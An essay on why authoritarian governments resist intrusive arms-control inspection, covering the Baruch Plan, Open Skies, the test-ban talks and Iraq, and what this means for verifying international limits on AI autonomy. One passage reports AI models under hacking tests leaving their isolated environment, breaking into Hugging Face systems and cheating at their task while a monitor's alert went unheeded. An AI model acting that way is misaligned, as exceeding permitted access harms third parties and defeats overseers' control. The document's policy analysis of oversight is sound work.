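# Authoritarian resistance to intrusive verification and the prospects for AI control agreements

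## Inspection, intrusiveness and limits on AI autonomy

Governments that sign an arms control agreement usually want a way to check whether the other parties are keeping it. Writing an annual report places little burden on a state. Other methods are more intrusive, such as letting foreigners enter a factory, question engineers or read files. Authoritarian governments have often refused intrusive methods, and democracies have raised their own objections. The same dispute now affects artificial intelligence, because governments have begun to discuss limits on what AI systems may do without human approval, and someone would have to check compliance.

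A government may sincerely want AI kept under human control and still refuse to let foreigners verify that it is. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) quotes the speech as one sign that the Chinese and American governments are converging on AI safety. It suggests that they could set up emergency contact points, form a joint technical working group and develop common methods for testing AI systems. None of these measures would place American inspectors in Chinese laboratories.

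### What counts as verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, defines it in nearly the same way. Monitoring is only the gathering of evidence, such as satellite photographs, sensor readings and inspectors' notes. Judging the evidence is harder. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, describes five stages. The treaty text sets out what the parties may have and do. Monitoring systems collect data on whether they comply. Analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders decide whether there has been a violation. If there has, they choose a response, from a quiet question to leaving the treaty. Woolf calls the decision about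 a violation political rather than technical, because the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt.

The wording of a treaty affects whether inspections can verify compliance. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads at the end of 2012, but they never agreed on what counted as one. Inspectors were still visiting missile bases under an older treaty, but, as Woolf explains, neither government could confirm the other's total because each counted by its own rule. A pledge that humans will stay in charge of AI has the same problem unless it specifies which decisions a human must take.

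On-site inspection is verification by foreign or international personnel physically present at a facility. It is one method among several, but many Americans in the 1980s treated inspection and verification as synonyms. Halsted, a former official of the US arms control agency, criticised this habit in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* in January 1988. Halsted thought satellites provided most of the useful information and that inspections could even lower confidence. If the United States suspects cheating, demands a visit and finds nothing, it may conclude that the other side is innocent or that it hid the evidence in time. This objection is a good one where inspectors are looking for something that could be anywhere in a large country, but weaker where they are counting what comes out of a known gate.

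Transparency is openness, which a state can practise without any agreement. Verification, by contrast, often depends on secrecy. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that companies will admit inspectors only if what the inspectors see stays confidential. Trust changes how much checking governments ask for. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. Enemies want to see a great deal of each other and show very little, but negotiators normally insist on reciprocity, so a government must expect to grant about as much access as it demands.

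No treaty is perfectly verifiable. The usual test is whether a party could detect a violation that matters early enough to respond. How large a violation must be to matter depends on what everyone else has. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) observes that hiding 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads has far smaller consequences than hiding 10 per cent of 100, and that in a world without nuclear weapons one or two hidden warheads might be decisive. The amount of checking an AI agreement needs therefore depends on how much a single concealed project could achieve, which is disputed.

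### A ladder of intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how much access a check requires to places, people, records or machines that a state would otherwise keep closed. Arms control has produced methods that run roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Declarations. The state reports on itself. Parties to the convention banning landmines send a compliance report to the UN Secretary-General every year.
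2. National technical means. These are a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, with which it monitors others without entering their territory. The United States and the Soviet Union had no other way of checking SALT I, their 1972 agreement on missile launchers, and they promised not to interfere with each other's systems.
3. Remote sensors. An international body runs instruments that send data continuously. The organisation behind the nuclear test ban has a network of 337 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, for picking up the tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles that a test gives off.
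4. Scheduled visits. Inspectors arrive at an agreed time, and the hosts can prepare. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, such visits confirmed that each side had really destroyed the missiles it had promised to eliminate.
5. Short-notice visits. START I also let inspectors pick deployed missiles at random and confirm that they carried no more warheads than their owner had listed.
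6. Permanent presence. Thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, under the INF Treaty of 1987, to watch what left its gate. The name for a continuous presence at a factory's exits is portal monitoring.
7. Access to staff and records. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency "any time, anywhere" access, so that inspectors could reconstruct what the programme had done in the past. Counting the equipment still on hand could not have told them that.

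Verification methods can be ranked only roughly by intrusiveness. START I obliged each side, on request, to open the roofs of its missile silos to the other's satellites, which requires more of a government than simply being observed from overhead. A sensor may reveal more or less than a human visitor would, depending on how its designers configure it. Negotiators can also make a visit less intrusive through managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The hosts may cover equipment, switch off certain computers, or keep inspectors to particular rooms. South Africa's offer of access at any time and place was unusual. UNIDIR and VERTIC consider such access rarely achieved and rarely desirable, and Mayhew and colleagues note that inspection rules normally forbid whatever they do not expressly allow.

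Resistance to verification is mostly resistance to methods that require the state to let somebody in. A government can refuse to admit inspectors. It can also camouflage a site from satellites, but they don't need its permission to pass overhead.

"Authoritarian" here describes a government that controls information from above and cannot be voted out in free elections. The Soviet Union is the standard example. *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer 1984), a monograph by a US Air Force colonel, describes Soviet leaders who decided what their citizens could learn and kept contact with outsiders to a minimum. Foreign inspectors interfered with both practices. But the definition covers ruling parties, monarchies, juntas and personal dictatorships, which have little else in common. The Soviet government was authoritarian both when it refused inspectors in the 1950s and when it admitted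 them in the 1980s. Shearer also expected some resistance from American companies with commercial secrets to protect.

### What a limit on AI autonomy would restrict

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that works towards a given goal over many steps. It may write and run code, search the web or send instructions to other programs. Its autonomy is how much it does between human approvals. A limit on AI autonomy restricts what AI systems may do without human approval, and proposals differ in which activities they would restrict.

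Some worry about agents that work alone for many hours, because they take many actions that nobody reviews at the time. Others worry about AI systems that do AI research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in favour of an agreement between the United States and China, describes a cycle in which AI systems design more capable successors faster than people can follow. The feared result is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The commentary suggests capping how long agents may work alone, monitoring how much compute (the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI systems) a company uses to run its own models, and preventing AI systems from starting training runs or approving new releases by themselves. A military limit would require that a person, not a program,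 decide on any major strike. The evidence of compliance would be inside command systems, which armed forces guard more closely than almost anything else.

The subject became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) confirmed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is easy to overstate, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, and security staff at both companies noticed the activity, which Hugging Face then stopped. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, as saying that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at its assigned task.

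Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. The monitor worked, but the people with the power to intervene saw no need to. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

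An outside inspector would have needed more than remote monitoring to learn about that decision in June. Satellite images can show a data centre and electricity records can show that it is busy, but neither reveals whether an agent has exceeded its permissions or who chose to let it run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a related point about purpose, noting that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model and a cyberweapon. Evidence about autonomy is largely in logs, code and employees' memories, so the most direct checks are among the most intrusive.

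Several proposals accept intrusive inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends placing full-time auditors inside high-risk AI organisations, as the US nuclear regulator does with resident inspectors at power plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists staff interviews as an established method, but suggests limiting them to a narrow set of agreed questions because the answers could reveal secrets. A commentary in AI Frontiers goes furthest with whole-lab inspection, in which foreign inspectors inside AI companies would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of compute use, and could question employees. Technical checks might one day reveal less, though the commentary acknowledges that they are not yet robust against a state trying to defeat them.

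### Control, promise and check

When a government declares that humans must stay in charge of AI, it may be controlling AI at home, promising other states that it will do so, or letting those states check. People tend to confuse these three things.

Domestic control of AI involves only a government and the people and companies under it. Xi's July speech called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which a state can manage on its own. Its regulators might see everything that happens in its laboratories without foreigners learning any of it.

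A promise creates an obligation to others but may add very little else. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own before it joined the international ban on them, so joining imposed no new restriction, and the ban had no inspectors. The promise President Trump and Xi made in November 2026 is similar so far. They agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how this would work.

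A government needs some control over AI to keep a promise about it, and it cannot answer for the conduct of AI agents that its own companies fail to supervise. Inspections, usually understood as a search for cheating, could therefore also expose poor supervision. Inspectors at an AI company might find no deception, only a warning that tired staff had dismissed. That could also be unwelcome to a government that has told its citizens and rivals that it has AI firmly under control.

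A check goes beyond both because it lets another state gather evidence and reach its own verdict. An arrangement can sound like a check without being one. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel could be valuable in a crisis, but unless the two governments add to it, it works like a declaration, because each side learns only what the other decides to tell it.

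## What governments fear from inspectors

Exposure is the harm a government expects from what inspectors learn beyond whether it is complying. This harm can be serious even for a government that has broken no rule. In June 1933 British ministers discussed whether the country could accept permanent arms inspection. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help France if Germany attacked, and inspectors would have shown the French how little help Britain could give. Coe and Vaynman (2019) quote the cabinet papers in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* and base a general theory of arms control on fears like this one.

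### Five kinds of exposure

Governments that refuse inspectors usually cite "security," which covers several different fears. These fears differ in who could harm the government if they learned its secrets, and what they would do.

| Kind of exposure | Who would use the information | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing targets | An enemy's armed forces or secret services | Strike a site or a person more accurately |
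| Revealing weakness | Rivals and allies | Press harder, or stop relying on the government |
| Revealing a violation | Other parties to an agreement | Punish the breach |
| Losing technology | Foreign armies and companies | Copy a design or find a counter to it |
| Losing control of information at home | Citizens, officials, officers and rivals of the ruler | Obey less, or organise against the ruler |

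One fact can belong in two rows. A plan of a ruler's palace can help both a foreign air force aim at it and a disloyal colonel plot against the ruler. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Covering a machine with a sheet protects its design, but it can't hide that a warehouse is empty or reassure a ruler who fears what local staff will tell inspectors.

A government that now complies with an agreement may still fear that inspectors will find an old breach, or a breach of some other promise, and that it will be punished for it. Iraq was in roughly that position for much of the 1990s. Catching a current breach of the agreement is the purpose of inspection, so strictly it does not count as exposure.

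Democracies share the first four fears. Between the world wars, American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. In the 1980s they worried that Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology. Democracies also have a mild version of the fifth fear, since a minister may not want voters to read about a bungled weapons programme. But newspapers and parliaments can often expose the bungling anyway, and the usual penalty is a lost election.

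Losing control of information at home matters much more to authoritarian rulers than to democratic leaders. Coe and Vaynman say that inspectors in a closed state might disclose the condition of the economy, the extent of corruption, or quarrels within the army and bureaucracy. Revealing weakness also harms such a ruler more, because less of it is already public. American officials thought their openness put them at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, which helps explain why they asked for inspections and Soviet leaders, who valued secrecy, resisted. If one person holds the state together, an adversary may also target that person.

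### The transparency-security trade-off

Rivals who both build arms often spend heavily without changing the balance of power between them. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. They show that if inspections had no other effect, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Since deals are rare, inspections must have drawbacks of their own.

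The model has two states, one that might arm and one that wants to prevent it. In each round the second state either makes an offer on the issues in dispute or takes costly action, which could be war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in weapons. Opening up makes a secret investment easier to detect. It may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors learn where things are and how well they work.

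A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. In lighter notation than the original, the first is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret investment costs k and produces the weapon with probability λ. N is the state's expected payoff once it has the weapon, P is its payoff if the other side catches and punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is what a state risks by cheating. S is the surplus the deal creates over what the two states would get if it collapsed. A state that cheats forfeits its reward if the weapon appears, or if the attempt fails and the inspectors detect it, which they do with probability τ. This inequality, the transparency requirement, sets a minimum for τ.

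The second condition is:

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the whole value in dispute, now and in every later round. The left-hand side is the sum of what the two states could get by abandoning the deal. A(τ) is the inspecting state's payoff from attacking or out-arming its partner while the partner is still open. The terms after it are the inspected state's return from expelling the inspectors and arming, where C is its payoff without a deal if the first attempt fails. The 1 stands for the current round, which the two states have already settled. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal. A(τ) rises as inspectors see more, so this security requirement sets a maximum for τ.

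A deal is possible only if the least inspection that would reassure one state is no more than the other can safely allow. The underlying problem is that the inspecting state cannot convincingly promise to ignore what it learns.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits and which other secrets are nearby. Uranium and plutonium for bombs come from a few large plants that work slowly. Turning the material into a weapon is a small, quick job that a state could do at any of many military bases and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors verifying a ban on that step would have to enter bases full of unrelated secrets.

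Data centres raise a similar difficulty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training itself. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. By the test above, they would reveal targets, weaknesses and technology, which Washington has as much reason to protect as Beijing. Daley adds that the records outlast the inspection, so a government must consider what better software could later infer from them.

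Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the years between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress, so the naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors inside the factories. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that such inspections were feasible, but Britain would not expose its stocks. During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. The INF Treaty did need inspectors, and both sides accepted them after negotiators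 dropped the idea of access anywhere at any time.

The theory explains well why states limited some weapons and left others alone. The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the cases matter but not how much of the failure the trade-off caused. However, much of the evidence for a severe trade-off consists of what officials said when they opposed inspection, and they may have had other motives. Before the INF Treaty, for example, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military had been protecting waste and incompetence more than fighting power.

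### An illustration with numbers

A calculation simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model illustrates how domestic exposure can sink a deal that looks sound from abroad. Suppose a government gains G from undetected cheating, loses L if caught, and gets zero from complying. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p, the government's average gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. It does at least as well by complying when that sum is zero or less, so p must be at least G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 3, inspectors need to catch only one cheat in four.

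Suppose next that the access required for this does 2 units of harm to the government's security, and that the deal is worth 3. The government comes out 1 ahead and should accept. If domestic exposure does another 2 units of harm, the government ends up 1 behind and refuses, although its weapons and honesty have not changed. Foreign negotiators who can estimate the security harm but not the domestic harm may conclude that the government means to cheat. They could rescue the deal by reducing the domestic harm to below 1 or by making the deal worth more than 4, but demanding more access would make refusal more likely.

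The threshold also rises with the gain from successful cheating. If that gain were 9 instead of 1, p would have to reach 0.75, and the access needed for that would presumably also do more harm to the inspected government.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the nuclear programme, and a new body, UNSCOM, would inspect the rest. Economic sanctions would stay until Iraq had complied. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. In July 1991, Saddam Hussein ordered the secret destruction of much of what it had hidden, but Iraq kept no adequate records, so for the next twelve years it could not prove that the weapons were gone. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and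 returned in November 2002. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found that the programmes it had gone to war over no longer existed.

The invasion produced unusually good evidence of what an inspected ruler had been thinking. American forces captured many of the tapes Saddam had made of meetings with his advisers, and interrogators questioned him and most of the leading officials. The tapes are more trustworthy than the interrogations because the speakers were not explaining themselves to an enemy. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, warned in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that prisoners feared prosecution and often repeated what their questioners already knew.

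Saddam had good reason to think that inspections could be fatal. The United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow the government. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Organisation had hidden weapons and also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about his protection. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. On the tapes, senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Foreign intelligence gathering at these sites also threatened Saddam's control at home, because the American government could pass what it learned to Iraqi plotters.

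A neutral inspector can protect a state's other secrets by telling its rival only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman accept this in principle, but the protection fails if the rival can place its own people in the neutral body, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs.

Iraq's leaders also feared the consequences of admitting what they had done. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, uses the captured records to argue that they tried to confess only what foreigners already knew. In the spring of 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and head of the weapons programmes, told the official drafting the nuclear declaration to leave out everything else. Tariq Aziz, a deputy prime minister, thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. In August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan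 and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Iraq's government worked out what he knew and disclosed it, partly by leading inspectors to boxes of documents in a henhouse on his farm.

The disclosure damaged Iraq's case because some of the biological weapons work was new to the UN, and Western analysts took it as proof of how well Iraq could hide things. The CIA's later review, extracts of which Time published, describes "clumsy but genuine" Iraqi moves towards openness that had seemed to confirm that Iraq was concealing weapons work. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a trap in which both further revelations and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. After Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide, according to a Belfer Center notice for a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer,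 also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. Pauly, summarising Braut-Hegghammer's research, explains that they feared angering Saddam even with disclosures he had authorised.

The evidence that governments fear revealing weakness to inspectors is thinner than the theory's fame suggests. In captivity, Saddam told the FBI that the lies about weapons were meant to keep Iran guessing (National Security Archive 2013). His account may be self-serving, since he might have preferred to be remembered for outwitting Iran than for fearing assassination. The Iraq Survey Group also found that Iran was the main reason Saddam wanted such weapons, but this does not show that he pretended to have them. Pauly found no new evidence of a bluff in the Iraqi records, and Coe and Vaynman think ample evidence contradicts the theory.

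Fear that Americans would copy its technology played little part in Iraq's resistance to inspections. Saddam did want to keep the scientists' knowledge intact, but so that he could rebuild the weapons later.

Saddam also weighed exposure against what Iraq would get for accepting it. In August 1991 he complained to advisers that Iraq had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq disarmed, and in 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official US policy. Saddam told advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. In terms of the illustration, the deal was now worth close to nothing and being caught was little worse than complying, so even modest exposure was too much.

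Pauly gives this lack of a credible reward more weight than Coe and Vaynman do, and each account explains something the other does not. Iraq shared documents more freely after Kamel had revealed its secrets, which fits a fear of punishment for past offences. It kept obstructing visits to palaces and security offices, where the danger to Saddam had not changed. Pauly also accepts that demands for such access had become too great for Saddam by the late 1990s.

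Coe and Vaynman's further conclusion, that there would have been no war without the trade-off, is doubtful. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into those who think the United States invaded mainly because of weapons and terrorism and those who think it invaded to preserve and extend its hegemony. If the second group is right, a clean inspection report might not have been enough. George W. Bush told an interviewer in April 2002 that "Saddam needs to go", seven months before the inspectors returned. When they returned, their chief, Hans Blix, found the Iraqis "almost frantic" to supply evidence.

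### When security is a pretext

A ruler who is cheating will also cite security as the reason for closing a palace to inspectors. In 1991 Iraq was hiding equipment for enriching uranium, and that September its officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with papers on its nuclear weapons work. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes a favourite tactic of delaying inspectors for an hour or two while staff cleaned out a building. American analysts came to treat obstruction as a sign of weapons, which would have been right in 1991 but was wrong in 2002. Even so, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam intended to restart weapons programmes after sanctions ended, although it found no written plan and relied on what officials had heard or inferred.

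Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of guilt. In Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser's (2017) model, opening facilities to full inspection harms some states far more than others, so an innocent state may refuse. Coe and Vaynman point out in the appendix to their article that, in their model, a state without a deal stays closed even though everyone knows it is arming. Its secrecy protects its position in a conflict but doesn't hide its intentions. Iraq does not fit this part of the model well, because it stayed closed after it had stopped arming.

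One way to tell a real security concern from a pretext is to compare the places a government closes to inspectors with the places where cheating would be easiest. If it opens its weapons factories and closes only the ruler's private quarters, the security explanation is plausible. This test could not settle the matter in Iraq, because the same organisation had hidden the weapons and guarded the ruler.

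A better test is to offer a check that would show whether the government is complying without exposing the supposed secret. A government that cares only about the secret should accept, or propose something that would work as well. A government that is cheating has to reject any check that would succeed, or remove the evidence first. Iraq and the UN Secretary-General agreed on special rules for inspecting the palaces, and the Security Council endorsed them in March 1998, but by August Iraq had stopped cooperating. This is weak evidence of cheating, because by then Saddam expected sanctions to continue whatever the inspectors found, and the earlier CIA infiltration gave Iraq little reason to trust new rules. The offer tests honesty only when accepting it brings a reward and the government believes its secret will stay protected.

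A government's response to an exposed secret can also help show whether it is still hiding a weapons programme. A state with a live programme would be expected to move it after a defection like Kamel's. Iraq instead handed over documents, and the CIA later judged that its major concealment operations had ended in 1995. American officials did not see this at the time, and Saddam got no credit for disarming. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he assumed that Washington must already know the weapons were gone. A government with a record of lying may need to grant more access than an honest one to earn the same confidence, so it faces the greatest exposure just when it has started to comply.

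## Why the Soviet Union refused inspection from 1946 to 1985

Between 1946 and 1985 the Soviet Union turned down most Western proposals for on-site inspection, though it accepted a few and made several of its own. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990) give a Soviet account of this record in *Verification*. They were diplomats writing after Mikhail Gorbachev had reversed the policy, so they had good reason to criticise his predecessors. Even so, they defend the refusals of the 1940s and 1950s as sensible for the weaker power, and call those of the 1970s out of date.

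### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for giving them up. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Its staff would be free to enter and leave every country.

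The American planners who first designed the scheme chose international ownership partly to reduce the need for inspection. An inspector who finds a government making plutonium has to work out what the plutonium is for. If only the Authority may make plutonium, any national plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. But someone would still have to look for secret plants, and Baruch's team relied on inspection more heavily than the original planners had.

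Baruch also wanted no country to be able to veto punishment of violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block penalties, and the Soviet Union was usually outnumbered there. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed this order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Governments would punish their own violators, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a New Zealand press report. On 24 July Gromyko rejected Baruch's main proposals, arguing that an independent authority was incompatible with the UN Charter, that the plan infringed national sovereignty, and that the veto had to stay, according to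 Papers Past's *Russia Rejects Plan*. A week later, N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports, he said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, uses Stalin's cables to explain the change. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification itself. In November Stalin approved a request from Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, to propose permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system.

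On 30 December, ten members of the commission approved a report that kept the main American terms, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) lists Gromyko's main objections that day, none of which was to inspectors. He objected that the report did not put the control system under the Security Council, changed the veto, and did not begin with a ban on the bomb.

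Moscow might still have rejected the inspections the majority wanted. Its later proposals allowed periodic visits to declared plants but no permanent foreign staff, and they included almost nothing about searching for undeclared plants, which a government that meant to cheat would have used.

The American nuclear monopoly was probably enough by itself to defeat the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Kokeyev and Androsov acknowledge that Soviet diplomats wanted proposals that would let their country catch up if Washington refused a ban. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. American leaders would not disarm first either. They feared the Soviet army in Europe while their own forces were going home, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. A less intrusive plan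 would probably have failed too, so the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence about Soviet attitudes to inspection.

### Control posts and Open Skies

On 10 May 1955 Soviet negotiators themselves offered to admit foreign observers, as part of an arms control package that the French negotiator, Jules Moch, said looked "too good to be true". *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths 1965), a study for the US arms control agency, reports that the package accepted Western figures for the size of armies and added a ban on nuclear tests. An international body would keep fixed posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of an army gathering for a surprise attack.

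The offer did not include inspection inside factories. The Soviet government argued in its document that states did not yet trust each other enough to open their industry to inspectors, and that a government could hide nuclear weapons from them anyway. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, remarked that inspectors could be in place without exerting control.

At the Geneva summit on 21 July, President Eisenhower proposed a different arrangement, Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower afterwards that the flights would be little more than a way of gathering intelligence and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower told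 Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, that he would have paid a great many rubles for such photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in time of war.

Eisenhower gave his advisers his own account a week later, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He said Khrushchev called the proposal mainly propaganda and asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May. Eisenhower said he offered to accept that plan if the Soviet Union accepted his, and that Khrushchev did not answer. Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, does not mention this offer and reports that Khrushchev accepted that the president was sincere. Bohlen's note is closer to the event but very short, so the omission is only weak evidence that Eisenhower did not make the offer.

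Kokeyev and Androsov argue that the Soviet Union refused because the photographs would have helped the United States aim its nuclear weapons, at a time when the American arsenal was so much larger that a first strike might have disarmed the Soviet Union. Bulganin also complained that the proposal left out American bases abroad. In October the United States offered to extend the flights to other countries, which would have covered those bases, but the Soviet government still refused.

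From 1956, American U-2 aircraft took such photographs without permission. After a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960, Khrushchev's *Summit Conference Statement* (1960) accused the United States of spying on military and industrial installations. He was right, and the flights show his fear in 1955 was reasonable. Because of them, refusing Open Skies also hid less than Soviet leaders had hoped.

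### How many inspections a test ban needed

Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958. Foreign instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does. Shearer considers this the main reason there was still no complete ban in 1984. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors, and in 1960 they asked for about twenty visits a year to Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation offered three, and Moscow withdrew that offer in 1961.

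Khrushchev renewed the offer in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He thought each country could police a test ban with its own instruments, but if Kennedy needed inspections to persuade the Senate, he would allow two or three a year. He also offered to place three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. The Americans had by then reduced their demand to between eight and ten inspections, and early in 1963 they reduced it to seven, while the Soviet offer stayed at three.

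Part of the trouble was a misunderstanding about how many inspections the United States would accept. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited him in April 1963, that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and the American reply had made him look foolish. The Americans also wanted to settle first how large an area a team could search and who would be on it, but the Soviet side would not discuss such details until the two sides agreed on the number of inspections.

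Suppose that instruments leave 60 unexplained tremors in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always exposes a test. A state that holds one secret test then has a 12 per cent chance of being caught with seven inspections and a 5 per cent chance with three. If ten of the tremors are tests, the chance of being caught at least once rises to 74 per cent with seven inspections and 43 per cent with three. On these assumptions, three inspections might have deterred a long series of tests but not a single test. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, though they might also have searched the right area without finding the test shaft.

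Domestic politics explains the deadlock better than Soviet fear of spying does, because four more inspections a year would hardly have helped American bombers find their targets. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Khrushchev had already used some of his authority to get three inspections accepted. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could monitor this ban without inspectors, and they continued testing underground.

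### Satellites instead of inspectors

Soviet diplomats at first objected to spy satellites much as they had to the U-2. In 1962 they asked the UN to declare intelligence gathering from space unlawful. They dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites.

Better satellites then made SALT I possible. Throughout the 1960s, American governments had held that verification required inspectors, and Shearer explains that the United States could sign the agreement in 1972 only after dropping this condition. National technical means, such as satellites, suited the Soviet government because both sides could use them and they put no foreigners on Soviet territory.

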